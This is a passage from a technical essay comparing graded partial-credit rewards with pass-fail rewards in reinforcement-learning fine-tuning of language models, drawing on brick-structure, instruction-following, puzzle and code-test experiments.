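The mean share is 1 only if every output has a share of 1. So if the policy can fully satisfy the constraint on every prompt, and nothing else in the objective conflicts with doing so, both rewards have the same best policies. Training should then eventually move past P1. In several other cases, the two rewards can have different best policies.

Some prompts are impossible to satisfy fully. A client might ask for five rooms on one floor, each with a door to the other four, but at most nine of those ten links are geometrically possible. A plan with nine links still earns a higher share than a plan with three, while the pass-fail reward is 0 for every plan. For requests like this, the share is usually closer to what the client would want.

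Suppose a request for a program leaves three conventions unstated, so the policy has to guess them. Each convention has two options, A and B, and a hidden test checks each convention. The correct combination is AAA with probability 0.30, BBB with probability 0.25, and ABB, BAB or BBA with probability 0.15 each. For each convention, the correct option is therefore B with probability 0.55 and A with probability 0.45.

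A program that uses BBB has the highest expected share, 0.55, and passes all three tests 25 percent of the time. A program that uses AAA has an expected share of 0.45 but passes all three 30 percent of the time. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the same form and states the general rule. A classifier needs only each label's separate probability to minimise the average per-label error, but it may need the probability of every combination to minimise the all-or-nothing error.

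Many training runs also subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is usually β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that maximises this combined objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose 2 percent of the starting model's structures are connected, 48 percent are near misses with a share of 0.97, and the other 50 percent have a share of 0.3. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the share reward still produces connected structures only about 5 percent of the time, and nearly all its other outputs are near misses. Under the pass-fail reward, the best policy produces connected structures 99.8 percent of the time. The results differ because raising the share from 0.97 to 1 adds only 0.03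 to the reward, and the penalty cancels most of that gain. Reducing β to 0.01 raises the proportion of connected structures under the share reward to 46 percent.

These are the best policies in principle, but training might not reach either of them. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time gets little training signal from a pass-fail reward. Still, the example shows that P1 can be more than a stage on the way to full connection, because with an ordinary penalty in place, a policy very like P1 can score highest under the graded reward.

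### STABLE: four rewards for a brick structure

Xu and colleagues trained their brick model, STABLE, with a graded connectivity reward and three other terms. They reported both the mean share and the full-satisfaction rate, so readers can see what the graded term achieved.

The model receives a list of occupied voxels in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and has to write a list of bricks that fills them, using eight types of brick. Many different brick lists can fill the same shape. The training data came from 47,389 stable structures that Pun and colleagues had built for BrickGPT, of which 4,785 were kept for testing. Xu and colleagues began with Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, and trained it to imitate the reference lists. They then used GRPO with eight brick lists per shape, and scored each list by adding four terms:

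- **Collision:** −2 for each voxel that more than one brick occupies, down to a minimum of −10.
- **Shape:** 5 × IoU, the number of voxels that the output and the target have in common, divided by the number that either of them occupies.
- **Interlocking:** 3 × the fraction of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two bricks in the layer below.
- **Connectivity:** 2 × the share of occupied voxels in the main grounded piece.

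The interlocking and connectivity terms are paid only if the bricks don't collide and all lie inside the grid.

#### What a loose brick costs

Adding the terms sets an *exchange rate* between them, which is how much one must rise to make up for a fall in another. If 3 percent of the voxels are detached, the connectivity term falls by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. An IoU gain of 0.012 makes up for this, since 5 × 0.012 = 0.06. In a structure with 200 bricks above the ground layer, four more interlocked bricks would also make up for it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but this doesn't change the exchange rates because it rescales the whole reward at once.

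A collision lowers the reward far more. One colliding voxel subtracts 2 and also removes the connectivity and interlocking terms, which are worth up to 5 more.

Suppose an output fills a 200-voxel target exactly but leaves 6 voxels detached. The totals below combine the shape and connectivity terms, ignoring interlocking, to show what these rates encourage. The last column replaces the graded connectivity term with a pass-fail term that is also worth 2.

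| What the policy does | Shape + graded connectivity | Shape + pass-fail connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the 6 voxels loose | 6.94 | 5.00 |
| Fills the same shape with bricks that connect | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Adds a bridge of 2 voxels outside the target | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| Adds a bridge of 3 voxels outside the target | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Deletes the 6 voxels | 6.85 | 6.85 |

With the graded term, finding a better brick layout raises the total reward by only 0.06 over leaving the voxels loose, and adding a three-voxel bridge lowers it. With the pass-fail term, each of these repairs raises the total by at least 1.85.

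Neither term balances shape against connectivity correctly for every loose piece, but the graded term has one clear advantage. Deleting a loose piece loses 5 points of shape reward for every 2 points of connectivity reward it gains, so deletion never raises the total reward. With the pass-fail term, deleting a loose piece earns more than leaving it loose whenever the piece is less than 40 percent of the target, so the policy could earn more by deleting a third of the object.

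Every target comes from a stable structure, so some list of bricks can fill it exactly without collisions. The interlocking term is harder to satisfy. In a table leg one voxel wide, each brick can rest on only one other, so no layout of that leg can earn interlocking reward. The reward might therefore favour thickening the leg, even though it would then match the target shape less closely.

#### What the training achieved

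After imitation alone, the model matched the target shapes fairly well, with a mean IoU of 0.813, but almost all of its structures had collisions. They averaged 661.5 bricks, many of them overlapping. After GRPO, 99 percent of the structures were free of collisions, the IoU was 0.907, and the average brick count was 216.5. The mean share of voxels in the main grounded piece, which the paper calls the connectivity ratio, rose from 0.05 to 0.97.

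STABLE took about 58 seconds per structure, compared with about 895 for BrickGPT with rollback and resampling. A version that skipped the imitation stage never learned to write a readable list of bricks, so the rewards could not separate better outputs from worse ones.

The *ablations*, runs with one or more reward terms removed, are more informative about partial credit. The appendix defines the connected rate as the fraction of readable outputs that pass the connectivity check, so this rate is the full-satisfaction rate for connectedness. The fourth column below is calculated from the formula for f and assumes both averages cover the same outputs.

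| Terms used | Connectivity ratio | Connected rate | Mean ratio of unconnected outputs | IoU | Interlocking | Mean bricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.907 | 0.722 | 216.5 |
| No collision | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.897 | 0.734 | 247.1 |
| No connectivity | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.919 | 0.709 | 230.0 |
| No connectivity or interlocking | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.978 | 0.069 | 387.0 |

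About half of the structures were not connected, even though the average connectivity ratio was 0.97. Adding the connectivity term to the other three raised the ratio by 24 percentage points but the connected rate by only 4. Most of the gain in the ratio came from disconnected structures, whose average rose from about 0.51 to 0.94. The term mostly turned badly broken structures into near misses, and most of the reward it offered was for that improvement.

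The interlocking term seems to have increased full connection more than the connectivity term did. With only the collision and shape terms, 2 percent of structures were connected, and adding the interlocking term raised this to 45 percent. This makes sense because a brick that rests on two others joins them. However, no run included the connectivity term without the interlocking term, so the connectivity term might also have helped a great deal if it had been added first.

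The run with the shape reward but neither structural term had the highest IoU, 0.978. Xu and colleagues observed that the model in this run tended to fill the target with many 1×1 bricks. A 1×1 brick can fill any voxel without sticking out, but it can't join two neighbouring columns, so the resulting structure has almost exactly the right shape but falls apart into separate stacks.

Each row appears to be a single training run from the same starting model. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to produce a difference as large as 0.02 against 0.45, but the difference between 0.45 and 0.49 could be noise. The sampling error on each rate would be about 5 points with 100 test structures and under one point with all 4,785, but even then a second training run with a different random seed could move the rate by several points. Removing a term also changes the spread of rewards within each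 group, and therefore how strongly GRPO responds to the remaining terms. No run used a pass-fail connectivity term, so the ablation doesn't show whether one would have raised the connected rate above 0.49.

#### Half connected, yet perfectly stable

Xu and colleagues also tested STABLE with BrickGPT's physics solver, which they hadn't used in training. The mean brick stability was 1.000, and so was the average score of each structure's weakest brick. This at first seems to contradict the connected rate of 0.49, because a floating brick scores 0. If half of the structures had floating pieces, the average for the weakest brick could be no higher than about 0.5.

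One explanation is that the appendix averages stability over "valid" structures but the connected rate over all readable ones. If the unconnected structures didn't count as valid, the solver never scored them. But Pun and colleagues define a valid structure as one whose bricks come from the library, stay inside the grid and don't collide, and almost all of STABLE's outputs seem to meet those conditions.

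The other explanation is that most of the unconnected pieces stand on the ground. A stack of bricks next to the main piece is stable on its baseplate but isn't attached to anything else. This explanation holds only if Xu and colleagues computed connectivity from which bricks support which, rather than from which voxels touch, and the ablations suggest that they did. Outputs with an IoU of 0.978 fill nearly the same voxels as the targets, so if touching voxels counted as connected, their connectivity ratio should have been much higher than 0.46. BrickGPT with rollback also combines high stability with low connectivity in this comparison, with a mean stability of 0.983 and a connectivity ratio of 0.54.

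The second explanation fits more of the numbers, though a score of 1.000 for the weakest brick is still surprisingly high, because it implies that almost no overhanging bricks rely on the grip of their studs. The imitation-only model's stability figures, 0.947 and 0.228, are harder to accept. They match to three digits the figures that Pun and colleagues reported for BrickGPT without rollback, a different model with a different kind of input. They may have been copied from there, so they are a poor baseline for judging how much GRPO improved stability.

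Running the solver on only the unconnected half of STABLE's outputs would settle the question. If those structures also score 1.000, they will stand on a baseplate but fall apart when someone lifts them off it. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the designer wanted to display the model or pick it up.

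## Deciding whether partial success should be paid at all

When a policy can fully satisfy a constraint on every prompt, graded and pass-fail rewards usually have the same best policy. The choice then depends mostly on which reward gets a given starting policy to that best policy. During training, the policy can get stuck on near misses for the whole run under a graded reward, or have nothing to learn from under a pass-fail one.

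### Four outputs under each reward

GRPO compares the outputs in a rollout group with one another, so groups of four are enough to show the difference.

| Shares in the group | Pass-fail advantages | Graded advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 1, 0.97, 0.97, 0.3 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.64, +0.54, +0.54, −1.73 |
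| 1, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first group the mean share is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.177, so the best output gets (0.75 − 0.5)/0.177, or 1.41. Partial credit is meant to supply this extra signal.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the second group has the same advantages even though its shares differ by only one percentage point. This is useful if the 0.98 output is closer to passing. If it scored higher only because its loose brick happened to be smaller, GRPO reinforces that chance difference just as strongly.

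In the third group, one output passes. Its graded advantage is 0.64, but each of the two near misses gets 0.54 because the bad output pulls the mean down to 0.81. Together, the near misses get a larger upward push than the success. The pass-fail reward makes both near misses less likely.

In the last group, a third near miss replaces the bad output, and the two rewards have identical effects because one output is above the mean, three tie below it, and the size of the gap cancels out. So under GRPO, a graded reward favours near misses only while the group still contains something worse. The policy may therefore stop producing bad outputs first and near misses later. But the second step needs groups that contain a success, and by then the policy may be producing near misses so consistently that successes hardly ever appear.

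### How a common near miss can crowd out a rare success

Shang and colleagues analysed this risk with their equation for how an output's logit grows during training. Its full form is:

growth of y's logit = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The sum runs over all the other outputs z. The vector φ(y) holds the policy's features for output y, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar z and y are. It is positive for similar outputs, zero for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. If all outputs are unrelated and their vectors have length 1, only π(y) · A(y) is left.

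Suppose a policy produces a mediocre output with probability 0.3 and the best output with probability 0.001. Their rewards are 0.8 and 1, and every other output gets −1. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1 − 0.699 = −0.458, so the mediocre output's advantage is 1.258 and the best output's is 1.458. Multiplying each advantage by the output's probability gives the growth rate of its logit, which is 0.377 for the mediocre output and 0.0015 for the best. The mediocre output's logit grows about 260 times faster, even though its advantage is smaller.

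Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is about 0.8. The best output's advantage is then only about 0.2, and its tiny probability shrinks the update further, so training nearly stops.

If the mediocre output gets −1 like the other failures, its logit no longer grows. Only the best output's logit grows, at a rate of 0.002, which is still slow.

Shang and colleagues proved that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. They compared two runs from the same starting policy, one that gives the mediocre output its own reward and one that gives it the minimum reward. As the best output's starting probability p shrinks, the first run takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to get close to the best reward, and the second takes at most on the order of p^(−1). The difference between these times grows without limit, but the ratio guaranteed by these bounds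 grows slowly. Making p a thousand times smaller raises it by a factor of only about 1.7.

The theorem also has strong assumptions. It covers a single prompt, with unrelated outputs and exact gradients instead of samples. The policy must also strongly favour the mediocre output already. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must have between 4 and 8 percent of the probability and the best output less than about one in a million. The example above is well outside that range, so it illustrates the equation but not the theorem. In simulations, however, Shang and colleagues saw the same detour from much less extreme starting points, with the mediocre output at 50 percent and the best at 5 to 15 percent. The delay was longer when the best output started out less likely.

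#### Similar and dissimilar near misses

If the mediocre and best outputs are similar, the result can reverse. If their features are opposed, every update towards the mediocre output also lowers the best output's logit. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay is longer in this case, and that from some starting points the policy never reaches the best output.

If the mediocre and best outputs are similar enough, making the mediocre one more likely also makes the best one more likely, and the extra delay disappears. Above a certain similarity, partial credit becomes necessary, because giving the mediocre output the minimum reward makes the best output less likely too, and the policy never gets close to the best reward.

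Two near misses that satisfy the same share of constraints can deserve different rewards. A table with one misplaced brick has nearly all the same tokens as a connected table, so learning to write the first probably helps with the second. A table made of separate stacks of 1×1 bricks, like those from the STABLE run without structural terms, may fill the right shape but is built differently from a connected table.

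### Two instructions at a time

Shang and colleagues tested the theory on language models. They took 4,000 user requests and added the same two instructions to each, chosen from IFBench, a collection of instructions that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps of GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Each group had 96 responses, so it was unusually likely that at least one would earn the pass-fail reward.

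One pair of instructions required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the model followed one instruction far more often than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both, and faster, with the pass-fail reward. The other pair required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. The model followed these two about equally often at the start, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs.

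With the pass-fail reward, however, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs in this experiment and neither in the rest. Fixing the random seed didn't remove the variation, because small differences in GPU computation still changed the results.

On the first pair, the average share of constraints satisfied is about the same under both rewards, at roughly 0.5. But partial credit almost never leads to full satisfaction, while pass-fail does in about half of the runs. If the runs are independent, a designer who does three pass-fail runs has about a seven in eight chance that at least one succeeds.

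Once every response follows the easy instruction, the rewards in a group are 0.5 and 1, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as 0 and 1. A single success among 96 responses gets an advantage of √95, or about 9.7, under either reward, so the stall isn't caused by the second instruction being worth too little. The stall probably starts earlier, when training makes responses that follow only the easy instruction so common that groups stop containing any that follow both.

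An uneven start doesn't always cause this. The appendix describes two more pairs of instructions for Qwen3-1.7B. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for a response that starts with a verb and counts from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. In both pairs, the model was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, yet with partial credit it learned both quickly. With the pass-fail reward, it learned both instructions in one pair but neither in the other. Shang and colleagues found that learning neither was common under pass-fail when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start.

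None of these rewards measured whether the response answered the original request. The experiment shows which instructions the model learned to follow, but not whether the responses were still useful.

### When the easy part leads to the hard part

In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) describe a model that learned the simple requirements first and the harder one later. They trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes in JSON, a data format that a program rejects if even one bracket is missing. The reward was a weighted sum. One term gave 1 if the program could parse the output, and another gave 1 if all the required fields were present. A third gave up to 0.8 for formatting, and a fourth scored how much the recipe's content overlapped with a reference. Outputs that were too long or too short received a small penalty.

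In the first 100 steps, the model mainly learned to write valid JSON. Between steps 100 and 250, the content score rose more gradually. At the end, 92.1 percent of outputs were valid JSON and 89.7 percent had the required structure, so at least 81.8 percent met both requirements.

The terms did not substitute for one another. Without the validity term, the share of outputs that were valid JSON fell to 68.3 percent. Without the term for required fields, 90.5 percent of outputs were still valid JSON, but only 45.6 percent had the required structure.

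The order of learning was at least partly Hu and Wu's own choice, because they deliberately gave validity and structure larger weights, though they call it an emergent curriculum. They also didn't train with a pass-fail reward for comparison. The same model trained only by imitation met both requirements in at least 37.5 percent of its outputs, so training from that starting point with a pass-fail reward for the two would have produced plenty of successes to learn from.

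The easy part probably helped here because valid JSON can hold any recipe, so learning the syntax didn't interfere with learning the content. The alphabet instruction, by contrast, restricts every word of the response, so a policy that has settled into writing ordinary sentences that start with a verb is no closer to following it.

#### Starting points with almost no successes

The argument for partial credit is strongest when a policy almost never succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one exact film quotation and rewarded only the complete quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5 percent of the time at the start, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 percent, never learned it.

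Those two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting probability. But Clay and colleagues changed that probability directly. Reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when they first raised the probability by training models to imitate the quotation, and failed when they pushed it towards zero.

They then replaced the pass-fail reward with one based on *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. For a competition maths problem, they used a language model judge to give credit for any of five correct intermediate results. They concluded that a model can learn behaviour it almost never produces at the start, as long as the reward is detailed and correct enough.

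These conditions favour partial credit, because the partial scores guide the policy more accurately than they would for most constraints. The edit distance leads almost directly to a known answer, and the maths reward covered a single problem that the researchers could analyse in advance.

A pass-fail reward can give a policy little signal when the list of requirements is long. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), each answer had to meet a list of criteria. Only 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward under the pass-fail version, and some that scored as high as 0.92 on the criteria got 0. With groups of six, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups gave no signal. Under two graded versions, 62.2 percent of the answers received some reward. These figures measure how much signal the policy received, not how much its answers improved.

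### Warming up with partial credit

A designer can change the reward during training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to get a policy to start learning, then switched to a pass-fail reward.

Sun and colleagues took their main task from Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that language. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept only tapes containing a given colour sequence. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

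They compared three ways of training:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass-fail from the start | No progress |
| Share of tests passed throughout | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01 percent of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests first, then pass-fail | Nearly all programs fully correct |

In the third run, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps after the switch, then rose suddenly to almost 100 percent. Sun and colleagues call this *grokking*, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without any. At the speed they report, 450 steps take about 32 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, and many designers would have stopped the run before then.

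The rarity of successes helps explain the long wait. Each training step used 48 prompts and 16 programs per prompt, or 768 programs. If one program in 10,000 is fully correct, a success appears about once every 13 steps. It is usually the only success in its group, so it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. The policy can therefore learn from successes even when their rate is too low to see on a graph, and the warm-up may have worked by raising that rate just enough.

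The same long wait and sudden rise appeared with a different model, Nemotron-14B, and on a task about simulating bouncing balls. A warm-up of 100 steps with partial credit also helped on a puzzle family that the model could occasionally solve from the start, making later pass-fail training improve faster and more steadily.

Warming up with partial credit doesn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, and the policy never wrote a fully correct program. The main comparison also seems to rest on one training run per reward, and pass-fail results can vary a lot between runs when successes are rare, as the IFBench experiment shows.

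### Other ways to supply the missing signal

A policy that never succeeds can be trained on correct examples first, which is the most direct alternative to changing the reward. STABLE needed this training before it could write a readable list of bricks, and Clay and colleagues used it to raise the starting probability of their quotation. A few correct outputs may be easier to obtain than a reliable measure of partial success.

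Adding the right easier prompts can also help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, so training with a pass-fail reward taught it nothing. When half of the training data came from graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large graphs with the same reward.

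Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. With paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Sun and colleagues found something similar with two puzzle families of about equal difficulty. Practice on puzzles that also involved matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the main task, but practice on puzzles that involved treating colours as binary numbers did not. An easy prompt seems to help when it requires the same method as the hard one.

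Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two methods that reward intermediate steps, and both failed. These failures are limited evidence against partial credit, because the methods judged a step by whether continuing from it led to a correct answer more often. When no continuation succeeded, every step scored 0. The share of satisfied items doesn't have that problem, because a checker can compute it for a failed output.

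Graded rewards can fail even when they give the policy a signal to learn from. When Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models to complete the paths, 50 to 60 percent of the step scores were no longer zero, but the policy still failed and often filled its responses with repeated characters.

Larger groups also help. At a success rate of 1 percent, a group of 64 outputs contains at least one success about 47 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a group of 16, but requires generating four times as many outputs. A designer can also save successful outputs and add them to later groups for the same prompt. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, this made the sudden improvement happen earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level.

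Comparisons between these remedies should account for how much text each one generates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward that scored each reasoning step by sampling continuations from it, and those continuations made up 91 percent of all the generated text. On one model, this reward did better than standard GRPO per training update, but it ended 14.3 percentage points behind when both methods could generate the same amount of text. Using a checker to compute the share of constraints satisfied adds no generated text, which is an advantage over larger groups and sampled continuations.

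Some constraints need no reward, because a program can rule out invalid outputs while the model is writing. Hu and Wu tested this for JSON with a tool called Outlines. All the outputs were valid, but generation took up to six times as long, and the content score was 79.5 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for their trained model.

### Choosing from the starting probabilities

Before training, a designer can sample a few thousand outputs from the starting policy and have the checker record which constraints each output satisfies. The designer can then calculate how often outputs satisfy all the constraints, how often they satisfy each one, and how much the share satisfied varies between outputs for the same prompt.

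If none of n independent outputs passes, the true pass rate is probably below 3/n, the 95 percent upper confidence limit. A policy that fails a thousand times in a row could still have a pass rate of almost 0.3 percent.

A purely pass-fail reward can work even when the starting model rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 5 percent, 56 percent of groups of 16 contain both passes and failures, and Qwen2-7B learned its quotation from a starting rate of 3.5 percent. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents on specific capabilities, advises against such a reward unless the starting model succeeds about 40 to 60 percent of the time. Rewards do vary most within a group at around 50 percent, but that range is too strict as a general rule. More variation at the start also doesn't always speed up learning. In the theorem by Shang and colleagues, the reward that gives credit to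 mediocre outputs has the higher variance at the start but slows learning, because the variance collapses once the policy settles on those outputs.

The experiments suggest these starting choices:

| What the samples show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| At least about 3 percent of outputs pass | Pass-fail reward |
| Between about 0.1 and 3 percent pass | Pass-fail reward with larger groups and several runs, or a short graded warm-up |
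| Almost none pass, but shares vary within groups | Graded warm-up, then pass-fail reward |
| Almost none pass, and shares are nearly all the same | Imitation or easier prompts |

The boundaries are rough. The 3 percent figure comes mainly from one experiment with a short quotation, and the 0.1 percent figure from the number of outputs in a typical training step. With 768 outputs, a success rate of 0.1 percent gives an average of fewer than one success per step.

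The average can also hide large differences between prompts. If 3 percent of outputs pass because the model always solves a few easy prompts, the hard prompts belong in one of the lower rows. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that vary by prompt and during training, which would allow each prompt its own row.

Before rewarding items separately, the designer should also check whether outputs that satisfy the easy items are more or less likely to satisfy the hard ones. Suppose 40 percent of outputs satisfy an easy item and 2 percent satisfy a hard one. If the two are independent, 0.8 percent should satisfy both, or 40 outputs in 5,000. A count of 100 would suggest that learning the easy item also helps the policy learn the hard one. A count of 5 would suggest that the items conflict, and that partial credit could lead to the kind of stall seen with the alphabet instruction. This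 check is only a rough substitute for the similarity in the theorem, but it requires no extra samples.

Two other considerations can override the table. Partial credit should stay throughout for requests that are impossible to satisfy fully, like the five rooms that all needed doors to one another. The measure of partial success also has to be close to the real goal. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma considers shape overlap a fairly safe graded reward, but warns that a policy can raise its word overlap with a reference answer without answering the question, and that credit for a number close to the right one can reward faulty reasoning.

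A designer who uses a warm-up also has to decide when to end it. Full passes may never become common during the warm-up. In the puzzle experiment, rewarding only the share of tests passed never raised the full-pass rate above 0.01 percent. A better time to switch is when the share stops rising, even if hardly any outputs pass every test yet.

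## Does a higher share mean closer to success? Evidence from code tests

The case for graded rewards rests on the assumption that a policy with a rising share is getting closer to satisfying every item. Code is the best place to check this, because a checker can run each program against many unit tests, and several groups have trained the same model with both graded and all-or-nothing rewards. In the most detailed comparison, Li and colleagues found that rewarding the share of tests passed, which they call the pass rate, sped up early learning but gave no lasting advantage, and they then looked for the reason.

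### Two rewards on the same problems

Li and colleagues trained models on 3,521 problems and tested them on 403, all from two collections of programming puzzles, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. In each comparison, one run rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests, and the other gave a reward equal to the share of tests it passed. At every step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. Training lasted 768 steps, so each problem came up about 14 times. The runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a conflict between such a penalty and the last few points of the share can't explain the results.

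They trained three models with GRPO: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was their main model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained the main model with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each program with the average of the other 15:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the other programs in the group)

This is 16/15 times GRPO's rᵢ − μ, so the main difference is that RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of four programs with shares of 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54, the best program gets an advantage of 1.41 under GRPO but only 0.027 under RLOO. Small differences in share therefore have much less influence under RLOO.

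### Faster at first, no better at the end

Coding results usually come as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs written for a problem passes every test. If a model writes n programs and c of them pass, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 4 of 16 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 0.73. The average of pass@1 over all problems is the full-satisfaction rate. Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs per test problem, so their pass@16 is the fraction of problems that the model solved at least once.

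| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass-fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass-fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Under GRPO, the main model improved faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the pass-fail run caught up. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues think the lead was larger under GRPO because its division by the standard deviation amplifies the differences between partly correct programs when few programs pass every test.

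By the end, pass@1 was about equal in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in the other. Pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four. For the main model with GRPO, the pass-rate reward therefore led to about the same number of correct programs, but for slightly fewer problems.

A two-point difference is small on 403 problems. For the main model, both versions solved 216 test problems and neither solved 164. The pass-fail version alone solved 15, and the pass-rate version alone solved 8. Tossing a fair coin 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The pass-fail version did better in all four comparisons, but they share the same test problems, and each figure seems to come from one training run. So the evidence that the pass-rate reward gave no lasting gain is stronger than the evidence that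 it did harm.

The two rewards also taught the main model to solve nearly the same problems. The two versions agreed on 97 percent of the training problems. They differed on 97 problems, of which one version solved 52 and the other 45. If partial credit had helped the model learn a class of problems too hard for the pass-fail reward, the pass-rate version should have solved many more problems that the other version did not.

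Li and colleagues also tried a warm-up, using the pass-rate reward for 256 steps and then the pass-fail reward for 512. This gave a pass@1 of 40.6 and a pass@16 of 57.8, practically the same as using pass-fail throughout. Giving harder tests more weight, an idea that *Beyond Binary* (2026) takes further, didn't help here either. In the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues, a similar warm-up turned failure into near-complete success, but their model had never solved one of those puzzles. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many problems, so the pass-fail reward could reinforce correct solutions from the start.

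### Looking for the missing benefit

One possible explanation is that the pass rate added little information. If a program's tests mostly pass or fail together, nearly all pass rates will be close to 0 or 1, and the graded reward will behave like a pass-fail one.

The model was getting plenty of signal. Li and colleagues looked at the groups in which at least two programs got different rewards, since the model learns nothing from the others. In 77.5 percent of these groups there were three or more different pass rates, and 47.2 percent of the programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The next step was to check which direction that signal was pushing the model.

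#### Does an update make a correct program more likely?

To find out, they used a *probe*, a single small training step made only to measure its effect. The method comes from earlier work on how training a model on one example changes its predictions on another, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends to GRPO. The probe has four steps:

1. Take an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run, and find problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passes every test.
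2. Ask a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, for solutions, and keep the problem only if one of them passes every test. This left 392 problems.
3. Compute the advantages of the 16 failed programs and make one small update with them.
4. Measure how much the update changed the log-probability that the model gives to the correct program.

The correct program is only a reference point, and the model never trains on it. If a higher pass rate means a program is closer to success, training on the failed programs that pass more tests should make the model more likely to produce the correct one.

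In most groups, the change was close to zero. A pass-fail reward would have given exactly zero, because all the programs failed. Partial credit therefore moved the model hardly any closer to a known solution, even though this is the situation where it is supposed to help.

For comparison, Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The update then made the original program noticeably more likely, whichever reward they used for the other programs. A reworded copy is about the most helpful example a group could contain, so this comparison mainly confirms that the probe can detect progress when it occurs.

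#### What a near-zero result implies

Some algebra makes the result easier to interpret. Let gᵢ be the amount by which a small step towards failed program i also raises the log-probability of the correct program. For a small enough update, the total change is proportional to:

A₁g₁ + A₂g₂ + … + A₁₆g₁₆

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so raising every gᵢ by the same amount changes nothing. What remains is:

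16 × (correlation between share and g) × (standard deviation of g)

An update therefore helps only to the extent that programs with higher shares also have text that leads towards the correct program. If the total is near zero, either the share is a poor predictor of which programs do this, or the failed programs hardly differ in g.

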